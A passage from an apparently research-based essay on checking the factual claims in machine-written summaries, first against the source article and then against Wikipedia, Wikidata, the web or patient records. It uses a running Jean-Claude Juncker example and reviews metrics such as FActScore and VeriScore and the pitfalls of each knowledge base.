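A source check for this purpose has to return three answers, because a simple "supported" or "unsupported" would mix neutral claims with contradicted ones. Oukelmoun and colleagues built a suitable one from a small classifier trained for natural language inference. Their program cuts the source into pieces at five scales, from the whole document down to sixteenths, which gives at most 31 pieces. For each piece *k* and claim *c*, the classifier estimates the probability that the piece entails the claim, P(E | *k*, *c*), and the probability that it contradicts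 the claim, P(C | *k*, *c*). The claim's score is

Score(*c*) = max over *k* of P(E | *k*, *c*) − max over *k* of P(C | *k*, *c*).

A score near 1 means that some part of the source clearly supports the claim and no part contradicts it, and a score near −1 means the reverse. If every part is neutral, the probabilities of support and contradiction are both low, and the score is close to 0.

A score near 0 can also occur when one passage strongly supports the claim and another strongly contradicts it. An article might give a death toll of 12 in its second paragraph and correct this to 15 in its tenth. Selecting neutral claims with this method therefore requires checking that both maxima are low.

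In the Juncker example, the source article supports three of the five claims, those about the speech, the proposals and the remark about misery. The claims about Juncker's first name and office are neutral in both versions of the summary, so they go on to the search.

If the classifier wrongly marks "Vice-President" as supported, perhaps because the article mentions both Juncker and the Commission many times, the false claim won't be checked against Wikipedia. Wrongly marking a supported claim as neutral usually only leads to an unnecessary search, so it makes sense to check doubtful claims against Wikipedia too.

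### Finding the right page

Anschütz and colleagues' program first translates every claim into English, which gives it access to the largest Wikipedia but adds another chance to change the claim's meaning. GPT-4o then writes search terms for each claim. Good search terms were hard to produce, and the team developed a prompt with 13 detailed instructions by trial and error. The program sends each term to Wikipedia and uses the page whose title matches exactly. If there is no such page, it takes up to two pages from Wikipedia's suggestions.

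For both Juncker claims, the obvious term is "Jean-Claude Juncker", which matches the title of a page. "Juncker" alone could lead to other people with that surname. FEVER's annotators had the same problem with "David Beckham was with United", where a reader thinks of Manchester United but Wikipedia covers many other things called United, including an airline.

A simpler approach is to use the whole claim as the query, as VeriScore does. This works less well for false claims, because they often lack the words that would lead to the refuting evidence. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which is refuted by the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" but doesn't mention Hawaii. Similarly, a search for "Jean-Claude Juncker Vice-President European Commission 2015" may rank pages about Frans Timmermans or the Commission's other vice-presidents above Juncker's.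 Looking up the person avoids this, because the true claim and the false one lead to the same page.

The evidence for a claim about a person is sometimes on another page. One claim in the FActScore study was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked it as unsupported. Arbore's page doesn't mention the job, but the newspaper's page lists him as a staff member. A program that opens only the subject's page would make the same mistake.

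Some systems always produce a passage, even when the search finds nothing. *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Abdallah and El-Beltagy, 2025) describes a program that searches Google and prefers results from Wikipedia. If the first search fails, it tries again with keywords, and if that also fails, GPT-4o writes a short text to compare the claim with. This happened with a French question about the original name of the town of Kaspiisk. Abdallah and El-Beltagy acknowledge that the model may invent things at this point. The program is then comparing one model's answer with another model's memory, which should not count as a check against the world.

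### Picking the passages

A Wikipedia page can run to thousands of words, so the program has to choose which parts the judge will read. Many checks fail at this step. The first system that Thorne and colleagues tested on FEVER compared word frequencies to find the closest pages and then the closest sentences. The five closest pages contained all the necessary evidence for 55% of the claims that Wikipedia could settle, and the five sentences chosen from those pages contained it for 44%. With 100 pages, the first figure rose to 87%, but all of those pages then have to be read. In a sample of 961 errors, the system had found no correct evidence for 58%.

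Checking a claim is difficult partly because the evidence can be spread out. About 17% of FEVER's claims need evidence from more than one sentence, and 12% need more than one page. For example, checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives that county's rank by population.

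Anschütz and colleagues first replace pronouns throughout the page with the names they stand for. Juncker's page, for example, has a sentence that reads "He took office on 1 November 2014" and then gives the date he left. This is the evidence needed, but a method that looks for shared words would miss it because the sentence contains neither his name nor the name of his office.

The program then ranks the sentences with BM25, a standard formula that gives a sentence more credit for sharing rare words with the claim than for sharing common ones. The top few sentences may all repeat the same fact, so it selects four in a way that also rewards variety. Each time, it picks the sentence *s* with the highest value of

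0.7 × relevance(*s*) − 0.3 × (similarity of *s* to the closest sentence already chosen).

For both versions of the Juncker claim, a good selection would include the page's opening sentence, which describes him as "president of the European Commission from 2014 to 2019".

Checks that search the web often use less text. VeriScore collects up to ten Google results for each claim, but uses only the title, link and short snippet of each. Annotators found that 35.6% of the top-ranked results supported or contradicted the claim, compared with 13.3% of the last-ranked ones. Snippets are often too short to settle a complicated claim. For example, VeriScore could not verify that Japanese people had seen stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period.

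FaStFact addresses this by reading longer chunks of the retrieved documents. According to *ElementCheck*, FaStFact also saves time by extracting claims from a whole chunk of text at once and by skipping the search if the model is already confident about a claim. Skipping the search is a drawback when checking neutral claims, because the verdict then rests on the model's memory and readers have no passage to inspect.

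The choice between Wikipedia and the web as the source of evidence may matter less for well-covered topics. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in a SAFE-style check of answers about 38 topics. The number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. But these correlations are between totals, so the two checks could have disagreed about individual claims.

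### Judging the claim

Thorne and colleagues had annotators label each claim "Supported", "Refuted" or "NotEnoughInfo" rather than "true" or "false", because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. Annotators had to set aside their own knowledge and decide whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim.

The guidelines recommended "NotEnoughInfo" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" if the only evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can have two nationalities. Refuting the claim would take more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship.

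The true claim about Juncker is easy to check because the passage lists him as president from 2014 to 2019, which includes September 2015. Refuting the false claim also requires the premise that nobody is president and vice-president of the Commission at the same time. Most readers assume this without noticing, but the passage doesn't state it. The page also lists Timmermans as first vice-president, but this doesn't help much because the Commission had several vice-presidents. A sensible judge would still return "refuted", while one who applied the Shakira rule literally might return "undecided".

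| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim after rewriting | Jean-Claude Juncker was President of the European Commission on 9 September 2015 | Jean-Claude Juncker was Vice-President of the European Commission on 9 September 2015 |
| Source check | Neutral | Neutral |
| Query | Jean-Claude Juncker | Jean-Claude Juncker |
| Passage | "president of the European Commission from 2014 to 2019" | "president of the European Commission from 2014 to 2019" |
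| Verdict | Supported | Refuted, if the judge assumes that nobody holds both offices |

Clear refutations of this kind are fairly rare in practice. Song and colleagues had three annotators label 320 claims from model answers, using the Google results that VeriScore had retrieved. They found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (42%). Refutations are more common in FEVER because annotators wrote its claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and its test set contains equal numbers of all three classes. A language model's false claims don't come with a matching sentence in Wikipedia, so a judge that does well on FEVER may have little evidence to use when checking real output.

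Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single class, "unsupported". FActScore was designed with only two labels. Its automatic judge receives the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?", and the program compares the probabilities of the two answers. The label "not supported" covers different kinds of problems. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts with this label from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact. Another 7 were errors that could be found only by reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia did not mention something it would be expected to mention. The other 10 included subjective statements and annotators' mistakes.

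With only two labels, the claim that Juncker was vice-president gets the same label as a claim about an obscure local official whom Wikipedia doesn't mention. A checker for neutral claims should use separate labels for "refuted" and "undecided", even if it seldom uses "refuted".

### From verdicts to a score

To compare language models, researchers usually reduce the verdicts to one number. For a response *y* with a set of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge base *C*, FActScore first calculates the share of facts that the knowledge base supports:

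*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions. It can also raise its score by writing less and keeping to facts it is likely to get right.

The formula assumes that no one would dispute whether the knowledge base supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the knowledge base doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. For summaries, it is hard to accept that all facts matter equally. A summary that invents a person's office but gets four minor details right scores 0.8, the same as a summary that gets one of five minor details wrong.

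SAFE and VeriScore add a reward for length. If a response contains *S* supported claims out of *n*, its precision is *P* = *S*/*n* and its recall is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the number of supported claims expected of a complete answer. The final score is the harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if no claim is supported. The score depends heavily on *K*. According to Bang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 under SAFE with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. Rewarding length may suit open-ended questions, but it would penalise a one-sentence summary for being brief, which is the purpose of the task.

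### Agreement with human labels

The human labels are reasonably consistent. Five annotators labelled the same 7,506 FEVER claims with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.68. For VeriScore, all three annotators agreed on 82% of the 50 claims they all labelled, with a kappa of 0.73. In the FActScore study, pairs of annotators agreed on 96% of facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

Automatic judges did less well, mostly because of the search. The FEVER system chose the right label for 50.9% of claims in the test set, where random guessing would give about 33%. When Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", the figure fell to 31.9%. The same type of judge was right about 81% of the time on development data when given the correct sentences. By 2024, VeriScore's judge, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters,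 reached an F1 score of 0.841 against the human labels for supported and unsupported claims. That test started from search results already retrieved, so it doesn't measure whether the search had missed better evidence. SAFE's developers claimed that it works on a wide range of topics, but Song and colleagues note that it had been evaluated only on FActScore's biographies.

FActScore has the most impressive result, an automatic estimate that differs from the human score by less than 2 percentage points, but that figure needs careful interpretation. The table shows the human scores, the estimates by two automatic judges, and the scores random verdicts would give.

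| Who judged the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA 7B with retrieval and a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Neither automatic judge came within 2 points of the human score for all three models. LLaMA, combined with a second test of each fact based on word probabilities, was close for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT, used as a judge, was close only for PerplexityAI. A user who doesn't know the human score can't tell which judge to trust, and Min and colleagues recommend running both.

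Random verdicts are useless for any particular fact, yet they give averages only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT. An average can be accurate because false approvals and false rejections cancel out. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT, as a judge, was better than LLaMA on individual facts but had less accurate averages because it tended to approve too many. Accurate averages are enough for ranking language models, but deciding whether to keep "President" or "Vice-President" in a summary requires the individual verdict to be right. We can therefore infer little from the 2-point figure about how well FActScore would do that job.

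### What changes when the source check comes first

FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact all check claims against world knowledge without first comparing them with a source document. This is reasonable because they were designed to test answers that a model writes from memory, which have no source. They are less suitable for summaries unless someone adds the comparison. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe FActScore as "orthogonal" to their own work because it measures agreement with world knowledge rather than with a given document.

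Suppose that, for the Juncker summary, Wikipedia confirms his first name and office but has nothing on this speech. FActScore would give the true version 2 out of 5 and the false version 1 out of 5. Both scores are low, although the true version contains no errors and the article supports all three of its claims about the speech. If the program checks the source article first, it accepts those three claims and searches only for the other two. It then finds support for all five claims in the true version and refutes one claim in the false version.

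Giving the tools the source document as additional evidence, as Liu and colleagues did, prevents unfair penalties but still produces one undivided score, which doesn't show whether support for a claim came from the source or from the web. Keeping the results separate gives an editor, or a program that revises summaries, more to act on:

| Relation to the source | World check | What to do with the claim |
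|---|---|---|
| Supported | Not needed if the source is trustworthy | Keep it, with a reference to the passage in the source |
| Contradicted | Optional | Correct it to match the source, or delete it |
| Neutral | Supported | Keep it if the task allows additions, with a reference to the page |
| Neutral | Refuted | Delete it, or replace it with what the page states |
| Neutral | Undecided | Apply a policy set in advance, since neither text settles it |

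A source check that outputs only a single number can't replace the rest of the procedure. Oukelmoun and colleagues combine their claim scores with a geometric mean and subtract the result from 1, so that a high value indicates a problem. A summary with four claims that score 0.95 and one neutral claim that scores 0.01 gets 0.62, which is above their threshold of 0.5, so the program flags the whole summary. It would flag both the summary with "President" and the one with "Vice-President". Sending only the neutral claim to Wikipedia requires the individual claim scores, because the combined score doesn't show which claim is neutral.

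Checking the source first also saves money. Of the entities that Cao and colleagues annotated, a perfect source check would have left only 30% for the external check. The saving can be considerable, since Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 responses with the original VeriScore, or about $2.60 each. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reduces the cost by having one model extract and verify all the claims in a single pass. This is hard to combine with a source check, which has to happen between extraction and verification.

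Claims that the source contradicts may also be worth checking against Wikipedia if the source's accuracy is in doubt. For example, if the source gives the wrong year for Google's founding and the model gives the right one, an automatic correction would replace the right year with the wrong one. Checking Wikipedia would show that the source is wrong.

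## Which knowledge base should the check consult, and how far can it be trusted?

The right knowledge base depends on what the claim is about. Wikipedia is enough to check what office Jean-Claude Juncker held, but it has no page on most local councillors and nothing on an ordinary hospital patient. The open web covers far more, but nobody has reviewed many of its pages. Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, covers less than either but gives short, exact answers. The only evidence for some claims is in private records.

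| Knowledge base | Coverage | Precision | Freshness | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | Good for well-known people, places and events | Mostly high, though pages sometimes contradict each other | Editors update pages constantly, but downloaded copies age | Good: pages cite sources and keep their old versions |
| Wikidata | Only facts that fit a fixed list of properties, with many gaps | High if the checker picks the right entity and property | Often shows the current value first | Very good: one statement to inspect |
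| Open web | Widest | Varies from page to page | Best for recent events | Poor: pages and search rankings change |
| Domain records | Detailed on their own subject, nothing beyond it | High, apart from mistakes in the record | As recent as the last entry | Good, but only for people with access |

A language model's own memory could be added as a fifth row, but it offers no passage to audit.

### The same claims checked twice

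The choice of base can change the results a great deal. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked the same machine-written biographies against two of them. VeriScore's verifier judged each claim once with ten web search results and once with passages from the person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. An average biography by the basic model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contained about 28 claims. The web results supported 12.0 of them and the Wikipedia article 5.5. The verdicts matched for 73% of claims, which implies roughly this breakdown per biography:

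| | Web supports the claim | Web does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Wikipedia article supports the claim** | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| **Wikipedia article does not** | 7.0 | 15.1 |

The web supported about a third of the claims that the article did not. Min and colleagues found a much smaller gap in 2023. They searched the whole web for support for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people, none of which Wikipedia supported, and found it for three.

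The two figures are closer than they look. Min and colleagues started from human annotators' verdicts, whereas the newer study used an automatic search of a single article, split into 25-word pieces. Some of its seven "web only" claims probably have support in Wikipedia, either on another page or spread over more than 25 words. The Wikipedia figure therefore reflects the search method as much as the encyclopedia's content.

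The verifier's "supported" verdicts were also less accurate with Wikipedia, the smaller base, than with the web. Two members of the team labelled a sample of claims by hand, using only the retrieved evidence. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts based on the web but only 76% of those based on Wikipedia. This tests how well the verifier interpreted the passages, not whether the passages were true. Still, someone who picks Wikipedia because it is more reliable than the average website may lose part of that advantage when the verifier judges claims against it.

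The switch also changed which models looked best. Two of the specially trained models scored slightly below the basic one on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues concluded that changing the evidence affected scores more than changing the training method did, which makes it hard to compare figures from papers that used different knowledge bases.

### Tracing additions through Wikidata

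Wikidata stores each fact as a statement with a subject, a property and a value, such as Wimblington → historic county → Cambridgeshire. Every entity has an identifier, so "America", "the US" and "the United States" all lead to Q30. A program can follow these links without interpreting a paragraph.

Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, used Wikidata to find out where journalists' additions come from. They worked mainly with the BBC articles in XSum. Google's language software found the entities in each article and its reference summary and matched them to Wikidata identifiers. They then collected every Wikidata statement about the article's entities and checked whether the entities found only in the summary appeared among the values of those statements.

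Of the places named in the reference summaries, 59.9% were not in the article. The team could trace 31.6% of these in one step from something that was. Other kinds of entity were harder to trace (the last column is calculated from the two before it):

| Type of entity | In the article | Found only through Wikidata | Share of missing entities traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 40% | 19% | 32% |
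| Organisations | 40% | 13% | 22% |
| Works of art | 32% | 15% | 22% |
| Events | 21% | 12% | 15% |
| People | 29% | 8% | 11% |

Longer chains barely helped. For places, a second step raised total coverage from 59.8% to 60.2%, while the average number of statements to consider rose from 790 to 5,365. Dong and colleagues attribute the untraced additions to gaps in Wikidata and its limited set of properties, among other causes.

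A trace is also weaker evidence than a supporting passage. It shows that Wikidata connects two entities, but not that they are connected in the way the summary claims. If an article mentions a politician, Wikidata may link her directly to her birthplace, so a summary that wrongly says she gave her speech there would still contain a "traceable" place. With hundreds of statements per article, some matches are bound to be accidental. The shares in the table are best read as how often Wikidata covers details added by journalists, who were presumably right in most cases.

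The team also built a program to correct summaries. One article described a fire at Plasgran, a firm in Wimblington, and a summary by the language model T5 placed the fire at "a recycling centre in Oxfordshire". The article names no county, so the claim is neutral (unless the reader knows where Wimblington is). The correction had three stages:

1. **Mask.** The program found the entities in the summary and replaced them with blanks, which left a skeleton of the sentence.
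2. **Look up.** A second model, FILM, read the article together with the skeleton. FILM has a memory of facts, in which each key is a subject and a property, and each value is the matching object. For every blank, it compared its internal representation of the context with the keys and retrieved the values of the best matches.
3. **Refill.** FILM used the context and the retrieved values to predict an entity for each blank.

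In this case it replaced Oxfordshire with Cambridgeshire, which is correct.

The team used a separate memory because 790 statements of about eight tokens each, attached to the article, did not fit into T5's limit of 1,024 tokens. It had first tried attaching as many as would fit, which raised a standard consistency score from 23.71 to 24.15. Randomly chosen facts raised it to 24.11, so there was little evidence that the model was using the relevant ones.

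FILM did better, but only for places. The scores here are the percentage of entities that matched the journalist's, before and after revision:

| Type of entity | Not in the article | In the article |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68.7 → 73.4 | 64.3 → 65.3 |
| People | 80.0 → 76.1 | 79.8 → 72.6 |
| Organisations | 66.8 → 50.1 | 74.0 → 55.5 |

This measure is somewhat strict, because it counts "New York City" as wrong if the journalist wrote "Manhattan". But that seems unlikely to explain a fall of 17 or 18 points. When people compared the original and revised entities, they preferred the revised one in 26.7% of cases and the original in 22.3%, and judged both wrong in 31.3%.

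Some of the damage was avoidable. The program masked entities whether or not the article supported them, so FILM could replace correct names. Checking the entities against the article first would have left the supported ones unmasked.

T5 and FILM are long out of date, and a current model would choose among the statements far more sensibly, but it would still be limited by what Wikidata contains. In 2022, Wikidata's coverage was good enough to help with counties and countries, where links are rarely missing and seldom change, but not with people's jobs and affiliations. Juncker's office is one of these harder cases, although he is famous enough for Wikidata to cover him well.

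### Checking clinical text against the patient's record

Wikipedia can't settle a claim about a private person. Suppose a hospital summary states that a patient was put on a ventilator because of septic shock. An encyclopedia article on septic shock may explain that such patients often need ventilators, which makes the claim plausible, but the article has no information about this patient.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks claims against the patient's own record instead. It splits the text into claims and the record's notes into short statements. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant statements, along with the date and type of each note. Llama 3.1 70B then labels the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

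One test summary concerned a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. According to the summary, doctors intubated him "due to worsening septic shock". The nursing notes recorded that it was for a procedure, so the program marked the claim "Not Supported". It marked another claim, that he had arrived with vomiting, "Not Addressed" because the retrieved notes did not mention it. Both verdicts required the patient's own records, which a general reference work does not contain.

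Whether the record counts as a source or as a knowledge base depends on what the writer was given. The language model in this study wrote its summaries from the notes of the same hospital stay, so VeriFact checks those summaries against their source. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had also spoken to patients and read notes from other wards, so for their summaries the record is an outside knowledge base. It is also incomplete, because the dataset contains only intensive-care notes and reports from radiology and cardiology. VeriFact might well label a doctor's correct statement about an earlier clinic visit "Not Addressed".

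To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, three to a statement. They agreed on 88.5% of short claims from the model's summaries and 73.3% of those from the doctors' summaries. VeriFact agreed with the final labels in up to 92.7% of cases. Chung and colleagues infer from this that it checks facts better than the average clinician.

That comparison makes the program look better than it is. The final labels came from a majority vote with further review, which removes individual slips, so a typical clinician would also match them more often than they match a single colleague. Clinicians also disagreed most about the statements that matter most. Agreement was only about a third on statements that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported". Selecting these statements exaggerates the disagreement because it excludes everything that all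 three accepted, but easy cases clearly contribute a lot to the high overall figures.

VeriFact also treats statements from the record as true. If a nurse enters the wrong drug and a summary repeats it, the check will mark the error as supported.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Most checks stop once they have found evidence that settles the claim. This is safe only if the rest of the knowledge base agrees.

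Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, measured how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. A program called CLAIRE searched for passages that contradicted each fact and flagged 44 facts as doubtful, and people confirmed 23 of these. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate is probably higher, since nobody looked for contradictions that CLAIRE missed.

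Wikipedia pages can contradict each other. One page correctly says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table on another dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. A checker that retrieved the table would support the wrong date and refute the right one, citing a genuine Wikipedia passage.

In a larger collection by the same team, 54.7% of the contradictions involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date or year. This is a problem for checks on summaries, because summaries often add dates and numbers. History had the highest published rate of contradictions of any subject (17.7%), and mathematics had one of the lower ones (5.6%). These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 3.3%, so the order is probably more informative than the percentages.

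The problem also affects the datasets that developers use to test fact-checkers. In FEVEROUS, which extends FEVER-style claims to Wikipedia's tables, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with something else in Wikipedia. A checker that finds the conflicting passage and returns "refuted" would be marked wrong.

The obvious remedy is to keep searching after the first piece of evidence, looking specifically for passages that disagree. That takes more work, and software is not yet good at it. On the team's test set, the best automatic system scored 75.1% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Software was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

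### Pages and claims from different dates

The claim about Juncker's office needs a date because he left in 2019. The evidence must also apply to the same date as the claim, or the check can wrongly refute a claim that was true in 2015.

Structured data makes this mistake especially easy. A query for the president of the Commission normally returns whoever holds the post now. Dong and colleagues ran into the same problem when Wikidata gave Joe Biden as president of the United States, although the news articles in their datasets predated his presidency.

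An old copy of the knowledge base can cause the opposite error. A copy of Wikipedia from early October 2014 would list José Manuel Barroso as the Commission's president, so a check using it would refute the correct claim about Juncker in 2015. A copy from the day of the BBC report would avoid both errors, but it would lack every correction editors have made since and might have nothing on a breaking story.

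For offices, addresses and records, a sensible procedure is to use the current page if it gives a period that includes the relevant date, and otherwise to use the version from that date. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so an auditor can usually recover what the checker read if the checker stored the version number. An ordinary website may have changed without keeping a record of the earlier text.

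### People who share a name

The page that supports a claim may be about someone else with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. On average, each name belonged to 4.6 entities.

Language models sometimes combine people who share a name into one biography, and checking each claim separately makes this error harder to see. For example, a swimmer and a footballer were both called Dick Hanley. If a model credits one man with both careers, the check may find a page that supports each claim and give the biography a perfect score, although it describes no real person.

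*Molecular Facts* (2024) tests a partial remedy, adding just enough detail to a claim to identify its subject, such as an occupation, a place or a period. For a claim in a summary, that detail should come from the source. If the article is about swimming, the query should be for Dick Hanley the swimmer, and a page about the footballer should count neither for nor against the claim. Wikidata identifiers specify the subject more strictly, but if the program links a name to the wrong person's identifier, every later lookup will return information about that person.

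### Languages other than English

In the SemEval-2025 Task 3 contest, 43 teams had to mark the exact words in a chatbot's answer that were false. The program from Anschütz and colleagues in Munich reached the top ten in eight of the 14 languages, including English.

This suggests that a check against Wikipedia can work well outside English, although the ranking can't be credited to Wikipedia alone, because the program combined its search with a second model trained to recognise typical patterns of hallucination, meaning false content. The program also translated every claim into English, which is a good choice for a question about a famous scientist but a poor one for a question about a village mayor whose only page is in the local language. The organisers reported that annotators often disagreed about which words to mark, which limits what any ranking can show.

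Searching the local edition instead doesn't always help. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, found that the Swahili edition covered the fewest of the concepts in the study. Of the 106 Swahili articles, 44 (41.5%) showed signs of being made largely by bots or with Wikipedia's translation tool. The rate was 15% for Hindi and 7% or less for most European languages. These figures are approximate because the study identified bots by their usernames.

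An article translated from English adds no independent evidence to the English one, even if it is accurate. A checker that counts the two as separate confirmations will be too confident.

### Machine-written pages

The same loss of independence is more serious when a language model wrote the page. If a model invents an office for Juncker, someone publishes the text, and a search later retrieves it, the invention will look confirmed. This can happen even if the page isn't a copy of the summary under test, because another model with similar training may have made the same mistake.

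Three measurements from 2026 show how much of the web is now machine-written:

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages with text that AI wrote or edited, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages with significant signs of AI authorship, July 2026 | 10% |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New English articles that are mainly AI-generated, since early 2025 | about half |

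Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed more than 5 million pages and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports uncorrected results from a single detector, which probably explains part of the gap between their estimates. Pew's sample also includes many pages from before ChatGPT. Among pages published since, the share detected as AI-written was over a third. The highest figure, in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), covers only new articles and lists.

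Where AI-written pages appear matters more than their average share. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages and around 10% of .com pages. A search about a well-known politician will mostly return pages from established sites. A search about a local firm may return only pages from the bottom group, and web search is most needed for claims about such firms because Wikipedia does not cover them.

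None of these studies measured how often a machine-written page confirms a false claim. Many such pages are accurate, but even a modest number that confirm false claims could matter. Let *a* be the probability that a search finds support for a true neutral claim, and *b* the probability for a false one. If half of neutral claims are true, roughly as Cao and colleagues found, the odds that a supported claim is true are *a* to *b*. With made-up values of 0.60 and 0.03, the odds are 20 to 1. If machine-written pages raise *b* to 0.12 and leave *a* unchanged, the odds fall to 5 to 1, so one supported claim in six is false.

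Wikipedia is better protected against AI-generated text, but not immune to it. In 2024, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* reported that detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles as AI-generated, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of older ones. *Wikipedia officially bans AI-generated articles* (Çelebi, 2026) reported that the English edition banned such articles in March 2026 after its editors voted. Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* traces part of the dispute to a group that paid editors to translate articles with chatbots. Some of the translations went online without apparent review.

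A ban doesn't remove generated text that is already there, and some of it is hard to spot. Wiki Education, an organisation that runs Wikipedia editing programmes, examined 3,078 new articles from its own participants, and a detector flagged 178. According to hapticpaper's summary of the findings, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), few of the flagged articles cited nonexistent works. More often, a plausible sentence had a real citation that did not support it. Wiki Education's own *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* advises editors never to paste chatbot output into articles.

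This weakens one of Wikipedia's main advantages for auditing. A footnote shows only that a sentence has a citation, so when an error would be serious, the check should open the cited work to see whether it supports the sentence. The check can also prefer pages from before late 2022, which are very unlikely to contain chatbot text, but this doesn't help with recent events.

### When the sources disagree

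Consulting several knowledge bases is a natural response to all these faults, and journalists have long worked this way. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (August 2026), Xie and Ni turned the idea into a program for correcting news summaries.

For each claim, the program gathers the first 2,000 characters of the source article, the introductions of up to three Wikipedia pages and up to five web search results. Two language models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, read all of this and rate how strongly it contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, changes only the words in question. The process can repeat up to three times.

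The test used 100 news summaries, of which 43 were faithful to their articles and 57 contained a small planted error. On a 100-point factuality scale, the corrected summaries scored 82 and the uncorrected ones 81. The program left the faithful summaries untouched, but it raised the score of those with errors only from 67 to 69. When the team replaced Qwen-Plus with a Llama model, the program made no changes.

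Three human judges saw a larger benefit in a sample of 50 summaries, with average reliability rising from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. This rise is difficult to reconcile with the small fraction of the summaries it received that the program changed, because at least five of the 50 would have to go from the worst possible rating to the best, or many more would have to improve a little.

The scoring rule helps explain the caution. If one model is certain that the evidence contradicts a claim and the other is certain that it does not, the average is exactly 0.5 and the claim stays in the summary. A claim for which the search finds no evidence also gets 0.5, so it stays too.

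The experiment provides little evidence about neutral claims, because the planted errors were small changes to summaries that the articles supported, and the article alone would often have exposed them. Xie and Ni suggest a lower threshold to trigger more corrections, but that would not distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address. For the duke's title, a more useful output would be "undecided", with the passage that gives 1515 and the table that gives 1492 side by side, so that an editor could look up which is right.

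## What follows when the search finds nothing?

When a search finds nothing that settles a neutral claim, this counts against the claim more strongly if the search would probably have found evidence for a true one. If a summary names a president of France and no page about that person exists, the absence is close to proof that the claim is false. A missing page means very little for a town councillor, because most real councillors don't have one.

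Published checkers mostly apply one rule to both cases, but the rule varies from checker to checker. The choice of rule can change scores greatly. In Song and colleagues' sample, where 42% of claims were undecided, the share that passes is 55% if undecided claims count as errors, 95% if they are left out, and 97% if they count as acceptable.

### Neutral towards the source and the evidence

A neutral claim remains undecided when the source and the retrieved evidence together entail neither the claim nor its negation.

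The judge needs to read the article and the retrieved passages together. The article about Mr Juncker mentions his annual "state of the union" address but not his office. Suppose the search returns only a page explaining that the Commission's president gives this address, without naming Juncker. The two texts together show that he is the president, though neither does alone. A judge that reads only the retrieved passages would return "undecided" for a claim it could have confirmed with the article.

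If the source and the evidence really do leave the claim open, there are four possible reasons.

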